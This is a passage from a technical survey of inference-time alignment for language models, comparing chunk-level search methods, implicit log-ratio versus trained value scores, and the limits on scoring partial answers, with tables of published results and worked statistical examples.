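The times are less convincing than the token counts. Best-of-20 and CARDS both took about a twentieth of a second per pass, which suggests that best-of-20 generated its answers one after another. A graphics processor can generate 20 answers in parallel in little more time than one, whereas CARDS has to score a chunk before it can determine whether to draw another. Li and colleagues list running chunks of varying length in parallel as an open problem. In a system that handles many requests at once, fixed-length chunks may well be faster.

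**AdaSearch** keeps the chunk length and the total number of candidates fixed, but samples more candidates for earlier chunks. With 12 candidates for four chunks, it might use 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 each. Quamar and colleagues call their scorers process reward models, but the one for harmlessness is an ordinary preference reward model built on DeBERTa. GPT-4.1 compared the steered answers with the base model's, and the front-loaded schedule had a higher win rate than best-of-30 in 31 of 32 combinations of model and dataset.

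That comparison mixes the benefit of working in chunks with the benefit of front-loading. A test with beam search separates them. On the harmlessness task, the win rates were:

| Base model | More candidates early | Equal numbers | More candidates late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.2% | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.6% | 76.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.6% | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 86.4% | 83.2% | 77.7% |

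Front-loading adds 2 to 5 points here. Quamar and colleagues attribute this to candidates' scores differing more in early chunks. On 50 prompts, the variance of the scores was 46% lower for the second chunk than for the first, and more than 75% lower for the fourth. But if each chunk added its own part to the reward, a drop of this size would favour only a mild shift, such as 4, 3, 3 and 2 candidates, and a schedule of 6, 3, 2 and 1 would gain less than equal numbers. The success of steeper schedules suggests that the opening matters more than its immediate score indicates. This is plausible for harmlessness, where the first sentence often determines whether the model refuses. Quamar and colleagues expect other schedules to suit tasks such as code, where a final return statement may be critical.

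**Blockwise sequential Monte Carlo.** Always keeping the top scores can fill a beam with near-copies of one text and throw away prefixes that are only slightly behind. Sequential Monte Carlo is a standard statistical method that replaces the strict ranking with weighted random draws. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues apply it to 16 unfinished answers at a time:

1. Extend every answer by one chunk.
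2. Multiply each answer's weight by a factor that grows with the chunk's reward.
3. When a few answers hold most of the weight, draw 16 answers at random in proportion to their weights, with repeats allowed, and make all weights equal again.
4. For repeated answers with a low reward, propose a new last chunk and accept or reject it at random, based partly on how well short continuations of both versions turn out.

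The test in step 3 uses the effective sample size, 1/Σw², where the weights w sum to one. Four answers with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9, so they count as about two equally weighted answers.

The short continuations in step 4 replace a value model. If the reward comes only at the end, they estimate a quantity with the same form as the average of exponentials inside the soft value. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues mention earlier work that trained networks to predict this quantity, and present not needing this training as an advantage of their method. But the method has to generate extra text for each forecast.

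Chunks were 512 tokens long for mathematics and science questions and 64 for code. With Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on 500 competition problems was 49.8% without steering, 71.0% with steps 1 to 3, and 79.0% when step 4 was added. On graduate-level science questions, the corresponding figures were 27.8%, 32.3% and 38.4%. Step 4 combines new proposals with a look ahead, so these results cannot separate the two effects. The best-of-N baseline, which scored 65.0% on the competition problems, ranked answers by the base model's probabilities rather than by the reward, so it provides little evidence about whether this method beats best-of-N with the same scorer. The gains on code were larger, but the search on code used unit tests as its reward, and a learned scorer would be less reliable.

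**Value-filtered decoding.** Blockwise best-of-K changes nearly every answer, including those that needed no change. If an answer takes ten rounds with K = 4 and the candidates are equally good, the chance that the first candidate wins every round is about one in a million. Einbinder and colleagues designed their method to leave safe answers unchanged. At each token, it draws up to K candidates from the base model and takes the first whose value is at least a threshold c. If none passes, it takes the candidate with the highest value. The value model is a small network that takes the base model's internal activations as input and predicts the probability that the finished answer will be safe. It is trained on yes-or-no safety labels from another language model, not on preference pairs.

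For an exact value model, they prove a limit on unnecessary changes. If the base model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the share of its safe answers whose value ever falls below c is at most

(c / (1 − c)) · ((1 − p) / p).

The proof uses the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V. Among answers that turn out safe, these odds stay the same on average from one token to the next. A non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1-in-m chance of ever reaching m times its starting value. For p = 0.9, the odds start at 1/9, and the value falls below 0.5 only if the odds rise above 1, nine times their starting value. At most 11% of safe answers can therefore trigger the filter. With c = 0.3, the limit is 4.8%.

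A trained value model is not exact, so Einbinder and colleagues choose c on a separate set of safe answers to keep the rate of unnecessary changes below a chosen level. The filter works on single tokens, but the same limit would hold if it checked only at the ends of chunks, because fewer checks mean fewer chances to find a value below c.

The filter was compared with Controlled Decoding, CARDS and ARGS, with all four methods using the same trained value model. At a given level of safety, the filter's answers stayed closest to the base model's and were about as helpful as the others' or somewhat more so. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the training answers and judged the results, so the measured safety may partly reflect that model's errors.

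## Separate value models compared with scores from a language model's own probabilities

The implicit value score is the difference in log-probability between a language model fine-tuned on preferences and the model it started from. Weak-to-strong search used this score to choose between chunks. Integrated Value Guidance then compared it with a trained value model, whose output Liu and colleagues call an explicit value.

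### How two language models yield a value

For a prefix p made of tokens y₁ to yₜ, the implicit value score is

S(x, p) = Σᵢ log( tuned(yᵢ | x, y<i) / untuned(yᵢ | x, y<i) ).

A token with a probability of 0.30 under the tuned model and 0.15 under the untuned one adds log 2 = 0.69 to the score. A token that is half as probable under the tuned model as under the untuned one subtracts the same amount. The sum over all tokens in a prefix p equals log(tuned(p|x) / untuned(p|x)), because the probability of a prefix is the product of its token probabilities.

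To see why this is a value, suppose that fine-tuning found π*, the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective, with the untuned model in the role of the base model. Adding up the probabilities of all complete answers that begin with p, as in the derivation of the soft value, gives

tuned(p|x) = untuned(p|x) · E_untuned[ exp(λ · r) | p ] / Z(x).

Dividing by untuned(p|x) and taking logarithms then gives

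S(x, p) = λ · V_soft(p) − log Z(x).

The last term is λ times the soft value of the empty prefix, so the score measures how far the soft value has risen since the prompt. The term is the same for every prefix of one prompt, so it cancels when a search compares them. In the earlier example with prefixes A and B, suppose the untuned model produces each half the time. At λ = 1, the tuned model produces A 28.8% of the time and B 71.2%. The scores are log(0.288/0.5) = −0.55 and log(0.712/0.5) = 0.35. They differ by about 0.9, as do the soft values, 1 and 1.91.

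Zhou and colleagues derive the same result one token at a time. Each token's log-ratio is λ times the change in soft value that the token causes, so when the log-ratios are summed, all but the first and last values cancel. They use this to answer a standard objection to beam search, that the reward collected halfway is a poor guide to the final total. In their setup, the running total of log-ratios forecasts the final reward.

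DPO trains such a pair directly. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with S/λ in place of the reward,

−log σ( ( S(x, y_w) − S(x, y_l) ) / λ ),

so the preference pairs train the tuned model and the score together.

A language model's probability for a prefix must equal the total probability of all answers that begin with it, so an implicit score S can't give prefixes arbitrary scores, as an ordinary reward model can. If S were correct for every complete answer, it would also be correct for every prefix.

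Real data falls far short of this, since a preference dataset typically compares only two answers per prompt. If a winning answer should score 2, the tuned model can place the whole gain on the first token or on the last, and compensate by changing the scores of answers that nobody compared. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores of individual steps as "only weakly identified" for this reason. The soft value is also an expectation over the untuned model's completions. When a small tuned and untuned pair guides a large model, the soft value therefore reflects how the small untuned model would finish the answer, although the stronger large model will finish it.

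### Why weak-to-strong search can skip the scorer

In weak-to-strong search, the two small models only score the chunks that the large model generates. If their vocabulary differs from the large model's, the program converts each chunk to plain text and re-encodes it. The score doesn't use the large model's own probabilities, which is why the method also worked on GPT-3.5. Many developers publish a model both before and after preference tuning, so a suitable pair of small models often already exists.

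The tuned model doesn't have to write well to be useful for scoring. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Tulu 2 had a length-adjusted win rate of 9.0% before DPO and 9.5% after it, yet scoring with the difference between the two versions' probabilities raised Llama 3 70B's win rate from 34.4% to 39.1%. UltraRM, a separate reward model, scored the untuned model's answers at −1.07 and the tuned model's at 0.74, so DPO had changed more than the small gap in win rate suggests.

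The same pair of tuned and untuned models can also steer a base model token by token. This method, called emulated fine-tuning, multiplies the base model's probability for each token by (tuned/untuned)^β, the ratio of the pair's probabilities for that token raised to the power β. It requires a shared vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues tried four values of β and reported the best result. On AlpacaEval, Llama 2 7B scored 10.1% without steering. Token-level steering scored 9.1% with one pair and 10.1% with another, while chunk-level search scored 13.7% and 13.2%, respectively. Chunk-level search generated 16 candidates' worth of text per answer, compared with one for token-level steering.

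With GPT-2 guides, the better method depended on the task. Token-level steering produced the most positive film reviews, and chunk-level search produced the best summaries. Zhou and colleagues suggest that changing sentiment takes only small changes of wording, such as replacing "hate" with "love", whereas a good summary depends on longer stretches of text.

### Both scores at both levels

Liu and colleagues tested the implicit and explicit scores for adjusting token probabilities, for choosing between chunks, and in several combinations. Their method, Integrated Value Guidance, adjusts token probabilities with the implicit score and chooses chunks with the explicit one.

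In the first tests, both scores came from small GPT-2 networks trained on the same synthetic labels, and they guided three larger GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The "gold" scoring network that had produced the labels also scored the results. The search kept four prefixes and sampled four five-token continuations of each. When used to choose chunks, the explicit score gave large gains on both film reviews and summaries, and the implicit score gave smaller ones. When used to adjust tokens, the implicit score clearly helped with reviews, while the explicit score hardly helped. The combined method did best overall, though its results are from the best of four steering strengths.

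The AlpacaEval tests used larger models and two sets of guides. In the Tulu set, the implicit score came from the Tulu 2 pair and the explicit score from FsfairX, a highly ranked reward model built on Llama 3 and trained further on UltraFeedback. In the Ultra set, both scores came from Llama 2 7B trained on UltraFeedback. The search kept two prefixes and sampled two 30-token chunks to continue each. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, in percent.

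| Guides and target model | Unsteered | Tokens, implicit | Best-of-4, explicit | Chunks, implicit | Chunks, explicit | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Llama 2 7B | 10.04 | 10.09 | 12.00 | 11.96 | 13.76 | 16.46 |
| Tulu, Llama 2 70B | 16.93 | 16.07 | 18.70 | 18.57 | 19.32 | 20.72 |
| Tulu, Mistral 7B | 19.51 | 19.62 | 22.10 | 22.77 | 27.50 | 26.51 |
| Tulu, Mixtral 8x7B | 25.58 | 25.32 | 28.71 | 28.62 | 32.49 | 33.75 |
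| Ultra, Llama 2 7B | 10.04 | 11.53 | 12.51 | 12.36 | 13.31 | 15.92 |
| Ultra, Llama 2 70B | 16.93 | 17.85 | 18.58 | 18.20 | 19.82 | 21.69 |
| Ultra, Mistral 7B | 19.51 | 19.64 | 24.04 | 22.78 | 26.78 | 26.46 |
| Ultra, Mixtral 8x7B | 25.58 | 25.11 | 29.29 | 28.76 | 31.57 | 29.99 |

With chunk-level search, the explicit score beat the implicit one in all eight rows. On average, the explicit score added 5.1 points to the unsteered win rate, while the implicit score added 2.5.

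Adjusting tokens with the explicit score worked poorly. Liu and colleagues report scores from two reward models for it, but no win rates. On UltraRM, the scores of both Llama 2 models barely changed. Mistral 7B fell from 2.05 to −8.01 with the Tulu set's scorer and to −0.85 with the Ultra set's. Mixtral fell from 1.89 to −3.58 with the Tulu scorer and to 1.74 with the Ultra scorer. The combined method with the Tulu guides, by comparison, raised UltraRM's score by between 1.1 and 1.7.

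Using the implicit score on tokens did no such damage, but on its own it raised the win rate by an average of only 0.14 points. The evidence for using it on tokens therefore comes mostly from the GPT-2 film reviews and from the combined method, which beat explicit chunk search alone in five rows and lost in three. The combination won all four Llama 2 rows, by 1.4 to 2.7 points, but lost three of the four Mistral and Mixtral rows. The implicit guides were Llama 2 models, so their token preferences may have suited other Llama 2 models better. Without the length adjustment, the combination also won both Mistral 7B rows, which suggests that its answers there were longer.

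### How well the comparison holds up

The Tulu set can't be used to tell which kind of score is better, because its explicit scorer started from a stronger network. The Ultra set gives a fairer comparison, and the explicit score's average lead in length-adjusted win rate was almost as large there, at 2.3 points compared with 2.8 for the Tulu set. The lead shrank more on the other two measures, from 3.2 points with the Tulu set to 1.6 with the Ultra set in unadjusted win rate, and from 0.72 to 0.26 in UltraRM's score. This suggests that the stronger network played a bigger role than the length-adjusted results indicate. The explicit score still led on all three measures with the Ultra set, but the size of its advantage depended on the measure used.

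Several of the gaps are too small to mean much. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and all four gaps on Llama 2 models are below 2 points. The smallest is 0.75 points, for Llama 2 70B with the Tulu guides. The unsteered model's score differed by the same amount between the two sets of tests, from 16.18% in Zhou and colleagues' to 16.93% in Liu and colleagues'. Implicit chunk search with the same guides and settings scored 19.04% in Zhou and colleagues' tests, 0.28 points below the explicit result in Liu and colleagues'.

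The gaps on Mistral 7B and Mixtral, from 2.8 to 4.7 points, are harder to dismiss. But winning in all eight rows is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rows share the same prompts and only two sets of guides.

A figure caption gives N = 16 for the best-of-N baseline in the AlpacaEval tests, but the appendix gives N = 4, noting that four answers match the amount of text the search generates. Four is more likely, since the appendix tables and an introductory figure agree on it. If N were 16, explicit chunk search would have won all eight comparisons while generating a quarter as much text as the baseline.

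The baseline of choosing among four complete answers (best-of-N) with the explicit score beat chunk search with the implicit score in seven of the eight rows, mostly by small margins. Liu and colleagues left best-of-N with the implicit score out of their figure because it did poorly. Much of the explicit score's advantage in the main result therefore probably comes from judging text better, whether or not the text is finished.

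### Why implicit scores depend on exact wording

Liu and colleagues acknowledge having no theory for their results. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues give the best explanation so far for why implicit scores are weak. They trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models, using the same preference pairs and Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit kind computes its score by applying a linear layer to the network's hidden state (its internal summary of the text so far) at the end of the answer, while the implicit kind uses the log-ratio.

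The analysis examines how one training step changes the reward of an answer outside the training data. The explicit reward rises if the new answer's hidden state is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. Hidden states largely encode meaning, so the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred answer usually rises too. The change in the implicit reward depends on the actual tokens. Making one token more likely takes probability away from the alternatives, and the most likely alternatives are often words that would fit equally well. Training on "The film was great" can therefore lower the score of "The film was excellent".

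In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit models to score agreement higher. Both kinds were perfect on the original replies. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. The implicit models had learned to score replies by their particular words, and training had moved their scores for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

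On real data, the difference was smaller and did not always favour the explicit models. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
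| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Mathematics from another source | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Razin and colleagues also tested the rival explanation that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained both kinds of model to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models identified 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit ones, even though they could not produce a single correct route.

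This research covers only complete answers, but it fits the chunk results well. Two 30-token chunks sampled from the same place usually differ in wording throughout, and often contain phrases that the training answers never used. A ten-point lead in accuracy on UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the Ultra guides, would be enough to improve the choice between chunks. The third row of the table also suggests a limit to this pattern. A scorer trained on chat might guide mathematics or code better in its implicit form.

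### Why explicit scores can fail on single tokens

Sensitivity to wording is less of a problem when the candidates differ by one token. The implicit score also has a safeguard for fluency in this case. If the untuned model is being steered and β is 1, multiplying its probabilities by the ratio of tuned to untuned probabilities gives exactly the tuned model, which writes fluent text. The two models are identical when fine-tuning begins, so every log-ratio starts at zero, and the log-ratios for tokens that training hardly affects tend to stay near zero. A value model's scores don't start at zero in this way, which may be why starting the corrections at zero helped with rare tokens in the Value Augmented Sampling experiments.

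Chunk length also matters because a single token rarely changes the expected reward by much. If rewards of 300-token answers have a standard deviation of 1 and every token contributes equally and independently, one token typically shifts the true value by about 0.06, and a 30-token chunk shifts it by 0.32. A value model whose score for each candidate has an independent error of 0.2 would then have a correlation with the true values of 0.28 for single tokens and 0.85 for 30-token chunks. An implicit score adds up one error per token, so its total error grows with chunk length, as do the true differences between candidates. With an error of 0.06 per token, its correlation is about 0.7 at any chunk length. The two scores would be equally accurate for chunks of around 12 tokens.

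The numbers are illustrative. A real value model makes similar errors on two prefixes that differ by one token, so much of the error cancels. But the calculation shows that the pattern Liu and colleagues found can arise even if the two scores don't represent fundamentally different things.

It doesn't explain why explicit token steering severely degraded Mistral's output but left Llama 2's nearly unchanged. Part of the cause may be the steering strength, which Liu and colleagues chose using Llama 2 7B and applied to every model. Tokenization may also have contributed. The Tulu set's explicit scorer was built on Llama 3, which divides text into tokens differently from the models it guided, so scoring after every token means re-encoding text that often stops mid-word. The harm was indeed worse with this scorer for both Mistral 7B and Mixtral, although the two scorers may also have differed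 in the scale of their scores.

Explicit scores can work at the token level. Value Augmented Sampling and Q♯ both use trained value models to steer generation token by token, and they clearly improve on the unsteered model.

### Training the log-ratio on prefixes

Gao and colleagues attribute the problems with implicit scores to how they are trained, so they keep the log-ratio and change the training. They train on answers labelled right or wrong instead of preference pairs. For every prefix of an answer, they train the average log-ratio per token to predict whether the finished answer will be right. This is similar to FUDGE's classifier, except that the prediction is computed from two language models' probabilities.

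The test uses ProcessBench, in which a scorer must find the mistaken step in a mathematical solution. The table gives average F1 scores, and a higher F1 means the scorer is better at locating errors. The explicit scorer is an existing model called Q-RM.

| Language model | Implicit, DPO on whole answers | Implicit, right-or-wrong labels on whole answers | Implicit, trained on every prefix | Explicit |
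|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

Training on prefixes closed the gap to the explicit scorer for all three models that had one. Even without this training, the methods performed similarly at picking the best of several complete solutions. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen, both older implicit scores averaged 46.7%, the new one 46.8% and the explicit one 47.3%. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that implicit and explicit scorers are equally accurate on familiar mathematics.

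The result shows that a log-ratio can score partial text well, at least in mathematics. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the prefixes, because the method also divides by length and adds a margin between right and wrong answers. Giving later prefixes more weight helped in choosing among complete solutions, while giving earlier ones more weight helped in finding errors. Gao and colleagues used the scores in reinforcement learning but did not try them in a search over chunks.

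### Newer tests of each score in use

A better search can also improve the results from an implicit score. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces beam search with Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to branches that beam search would discard. Each round selects a promising prefix, adds several new chunks, scores them with the log-ratio, and passes the highest score back up the tree. A bonus favours branches that the search has rarely visited, especially where the large model is uncertain about the next token. Finally, the method compares the complete answers it has found.

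Ding and colleagues tested eight models on instruction-following, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 pair as the guide and two reward models as judges. Tree search beat the unsteered model in all 16 comparisons and beat chunk-level beam search in 12. Beam search with the same implicit score did worse than the unsteered model in five comparisons, as did best-of-N. For the untuned Tulu 2 model, for example, UltraRM's score was −6.48 without steering, −8.04 with beam search and −4.37 with tree search. Some of the weakness of implicit scores on chunks may therefore come from discarding prefixes too early. Ding and colleagues did not run the tree search with a trained value model, which might have gained just as much from it.

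The paper defines the score for complete answers as log tuned(y|x) divided by log untuned(y|x), instead of the difference between them. Both logarithms are negative, so if two answers have the same probability under the untuned model, the ratio is higher for the one with the lower probability under the tuned model. This is probably a misprint, but the baselines used the same score. If the code follows the printed formula, their poor results are weak evidence about how well implicit scores work.

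*Merge and Guide* is the most direct counterexample to the simple rule of using explicit scores for chunks and implicit scores for tokens. It compares the two kinds of score in token-by-token steering with two rewards at once, and measures hypervolume, which is roughly the area covered by the best trade-offs between the rewards.

| Pair of rewards | No guidance | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
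| Helpfulness and humour | 9.46 | 9.65 | 10.95 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 6.87 | 7.12 | 7.18 |
| Faithfulness and summary quality | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.58 |

The explicit score did clearly better on helpfulness and humour, and the other two comparisons were close. According to the paper, this is because some preferences are harder to optimize than others. An implicit score is computed from the fine-tuned model, so poor fine-tuning also weakens the score.

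In *Merge and Guide*, each value model took about 22 GPU hours to train, while the implicit scores needed no extra training because the tuned models already existed. But during generation, the implicit score requires running two guide models and the explicit score only one, so the more text a value model guides, the more the compute it saves offsets the compute used to train it.

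## How accurately partial text can be scored

A score for an unfinished answer can turn out wrong because the rest of the answer may go well or badly, because the preference label used to check the score may be noisy, or because the value model may have learned imperfectly. Better training can fix only the last of these, but published accuracy figures usually combine all three sources of error. A scorer that picks the eventual winner in 65% of pairs may therefore be poor, or it may be close to the best possible given how much of the answer has been written.

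### What the unwritten ending allows

A simple model helps separate these effects. In it, the final reward is the sum of many small contributions, one from each stretch of text, which are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Two answers to the same prompt are each cut after a fraction f of their length. A perfect scorer measures everything up to the cut exactly and has no information about the rest, so it ranks the answers by their sums so far.

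At the halfway point, the result needs no formula. The lead at the cut and the change after it are equally variable. The ranking is wrong only if the second half favours the other answer (probability 1/2) and does so by more than the first half's lead (again 1/2). A perfect scorer is therefore right 75% of the time. In general, the lead at the cut and the final lead have a correlation of √f, and two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability

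1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

With ρ = √f, this gives 67% at a quarter of the length, 75% at half and 83% at three quarters.

Noisy labels lower these figures. If the label depends on the final lead plus random noise of equal variance, ρ falls to √(f/2), and even someone who knew both final rewards would pick the labelled winner only 75% of the time. An imperfect scorer lowers the figures further. If its error is independent of everything else and its lead has a correlation of 0.8 with the true lead at the cut, ρ is also multiplied by 0.8.

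| Share of the answer written | Perfect scorer, checked against the final reward | Perfect scorer, checked against noisy labels | Imperfect scorer, checked against noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 57% | 56% |
| 25% | 67% | 62% | 59% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% | 63% |
| 75% | 83% | 71% | 66% |
| 100% | 100% | 75% | 69% |

Halfway through the text, the perfect scorer is only four percentage points more accurate than the imperfect one. A test on 500 pairs has a standard error of about two points, so it could easily miss the difference.

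Despite these ceilings, a perfect scorer makes the best available decision by picking the prefix with the higher value, even if the other answer ends up ahead a third of the time. In a search, the candidates differ only in the latest chunk. For a ten-chunk answer, an exact score for the first chunk predicts which of two finished answers will be better only 60% of the time. Once five chunks are fixed, an exact score for the sixth does so 65% of the time. Yet under the same assumptions, choosing the best of four candidates at each of ten chunks raises the reward by 3.3 standard deviations, as calculated earlier.

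For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a prefix as the probability that the final answer will be correct. If that probability is 0.7, even a scorer that outputs exactly 0.7 can correctly predict the result of a single completion only 70% of the time. Nobody can observe the probability directly, so training estimates it from a limited number of sampled continuations, which adds noise. If two prefixes with success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 are each completed eight times, the better prefix gets more correct answers 72% of the time, the two tie 14% of the time, and the worse prefix gets more 14% of the time.

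The score of a partial answer cannot reflect which ending will follow, as an example from Nikulkov shows. Asked for the capital of Italy, a model might answer "Rome", "Rome, GA" or "Rome, also known as The City of Love". All three begin with the same correct word. A 32-billion-parameter scorer trained with Nikulkov's penalties on prefix scores gives that word a high score, then lowers the score when one of the wrong endings appears. The high early score was reasonable because most continuations of "Rome" are fine. An answer that begins "It is" scores lower at first, and its score rises sharply once "Rome" appears.

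Nikulkov also tests whether prefix scores behave like proper forecasts. If a score is the expected final reward, the forecast errors should average zero and should not correlate with the score. These checks are useful for detecting bias, but a scorer that gives every prefix the average reward for its prompt would pass both and still be useless for search, because it can't distinguish between candidates for the same prompt. Judging a scorer therefore also requires the size of its forecast errors, which Nikulkov measures too.

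### Value models tested on complete answers

When answers are complete, only label noise and the scorer's own errors remain. Mudgal and colleagues tested their scorers on 1,500 pairs from the training set and 1,500 from the test set of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons:

| Scorer | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CD-FUDGE | 63.2% | 62.9% |
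| CD-Q | 62.4% | 63.1% |

The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the two value models are indistinguishable, but the eight-point gap between them and the reward model is real. The value models do no better on the training pairs because they learned from the reward model's scores on Reddit conversations, not from the labels on those pairs.

All three scorers face the same noisy labels, so the eight-point gap reflects how much the value models failed to learn from the reward model. In the Gaussian model, accuracies of 71% for the reward model and 63% for the value models correspond to agreement on only about 73% of pairs, assuming that the value models have no information about the labels beyond what the reward model provides. Agreement would be about 81% if the disagreements fell on random pairs, but they are more common when two answers are close in quality. The label on such pairs is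 nearly a coin flip, so each disagreement lowers accuracy only slightly, and the gap in accuracy understates how much the value models failed to learn.

Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data and suggest looking for training methods that cope better with noisy rewards. The change of domain from Reddit conversations to Anthropic's dialogues probably contributed too. The form of the reward may also have contributed. They used the log-probability from the reward model's classifier, which is presumably log σ(s) for an answer with a Bradley-Terry score of s. That function flattens out for good answers, so scores of 2 and 4 become −0.13 and −0.02, while −2 and −4 become −2.13 and −4.02. A regression trained on these targets is penalized little for failing to tell good answers apart, although it can still learn to recognize bad ones.

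The paper calls good performance on this test "necessary but not sufficient" for a reliable value model. It isn't sufficient because a scorer can do well on complete answers and badly on prefixes. It may not be strictly necessary, because the test pairs come from other writers and a value model only has to rank text that its own base model produces.

### Agreement with the final label at each length

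Xie and colleagues took pairs of answers from the same Anthropic dataset, cut both answers after the same number of tokens, and measured how often a reward model gave the higher score to the prefix of the answer preferred in full. For ordinary reward models, the rate was 57% at 5 tokens and only 60% at 50 tokens. After training with SP-PRM, it was above 55% at 5 tokens for all the models tested and about 65% at 50 tokens. The training therefore had no clear effect at 5 tokens and added around five points at 50.

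Xie and colleagues compare these figures with an ideal of 100%, which no scorer can reach. A pair counts as a success only if the winning prefix scores strictly higher than the losing one. If both answers begin "I'm sorry to hear that", any scorer gives the two openings the same score, and the pair counts as a failure. If a tenth of the pairs have identical first five tokens, the highest possible rate is 90%, and a measured rate of 57% means the scorer ranked 63% of the remaining pairs correctly.

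Accuracy also has a ceiling when the partial texts being compared have different openings. For the earlier prefixes A (always a reward of 1) and B (a reward of 3 in 30% of cases, otherwise 0), ranking A first matches the order of the final rewards 70% of the time, and no other fixed ranking does better. With noisy Bradley-Terry labels, ranking A first matches the label only 54.8% of the time, as calculated earlier.

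The Gaussian model gives a rough but more realistic target. If answers have 100 tokens and the final rewards predict 75% of the labels, a perfect scorer reaches 55% at 5 tokens and 67% at 50. By this standard, SP-PRM's 65% at 50 tokens is close to the limit, and ordinary reward models at 60% have room to improve. The comparison is approximate because the answer length and noise level are assumed. The 57% at 5 tokens exceeds the calculated limit of 55%, which suggests that the first words carry a disproportionate amount of information about the label.

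AI judges were just as inaccurate on short prefixes. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge the prefixes in place of humans. The models' preferences matched the final label in fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens and fewer than 65% at 50 tokens. Guessing would give 50%, so the 5-token result probably reflects ties. The published prompt includes an instruction to declare a tie when two texts are the same, and the measure counts ties as failures.

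The reward models agreed with the AI judges more often, in over 65% of cases at every length. That figure has the opposite bias, because it counts cases where both scorers find a tie as agreement. It also measures agreement about which of two openings reads better so far, whereas a value model has to predict which one will lead to a better answer.

Reward models' confidence also grows faster than their accuracy. The average gap between the two prefixes' scores grows with length, and for the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM it reaches 63% of its maximum after 15 tokens. The smaller DeBERTa model needs about 35 tokens to reach a similar level. Agreement with the label rises so little between 5 and 50 tokens that a large score gap between two short prefixes is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

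### The case for ordinary reward models

In theory, training on complete answers doesn't determine how a reward model scores prefixes. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary reward models still work well if the text stops at a natural break. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama reward model on the Anthropic pairs, using prefixes that ended where the language model was uncertain about the next token. The gap between accuracy on these prefixes and accuracy on complete answers was smaller than with two other scorers, one based on the language model's evaluation of its own text and one on log-probability ratios. The prefixes' rewards also correlated strongly with those of the full answers. A second test, with a Llama 2 reward model on UltraFeedback, gave similar results.

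This explanation is plausible because a reward model learns from text that ends properly, so a prefix that ends with a finished phrase resembles its training data more than one that stops in the middle. Two side experiments with Mistral 7B are also consistent with it. Ending chunks at full stops instead of points of uncertainty raised the average reward from 12.17 to 13.44 and GPT-4's rating from 7.66 to 7.80. This took about 55% more passes through the base model, so the extra computation may explain some of the gain. When Li and colleagues generated four answers in parallel and cut them all at the same points, using the average uncertainty, the reward fell to 9.74. GPT-4's rating hardly changed, at 7.48, so answer quality may have fallen less than the reward did.

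Li and colleagues go further and propose that, at these breaks, the reward of a prefix approximates its mean value. If so, training a value model would be unnecessary. But they also report that the reward model's scores rise with length on average, even for text that the base model generated. Averaged over everything the base model might write, the mean value is the same at every length, because the average forecast must equal the average outcome. The scores must therefore differ from the mean value, at least by an amount that depends on length.

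This error does no harm when all the candidates have the same length, and CARDS compensates for it with a target that rises through the answer. Without such a correction, a search that compares finished answers with unfinished ones will tend to favour the longer text.

Quamar and colleagues dispute the need for natural breaks and use fixed chunks of 32 tokens. On 50 prompts from the Anthropic data, they compared the DeBERTa reward model's scores for partial and complete answers by Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation was 0.51 after the first chunk and 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which depends only on rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Ignoring ties, the partial scores therefore put 71% of pairs of texts in the same order as the complete scores after one chunk, and 92% after three. Quamar and colleagues conclude that partial rewards strongly predict final ones. The correlation of 0.81 at 100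 tokens in *InCo-DPO* seems to support this.

### Why high correlations do not mean good choices

A search compares candidates for one prompt, but these correlations also reflect differences between prompts. Some prompts tend to get higher rewards than others, and a scorer can detect which ones without reading the answer.

Suppose half of the variance in final rewards comes from the prompt and half from the answer, with the answer's part building up evenly as in the Gaussian model. The correlation across prompts is then √((1 + f)/2), compared with √f among answers to a single prompt.

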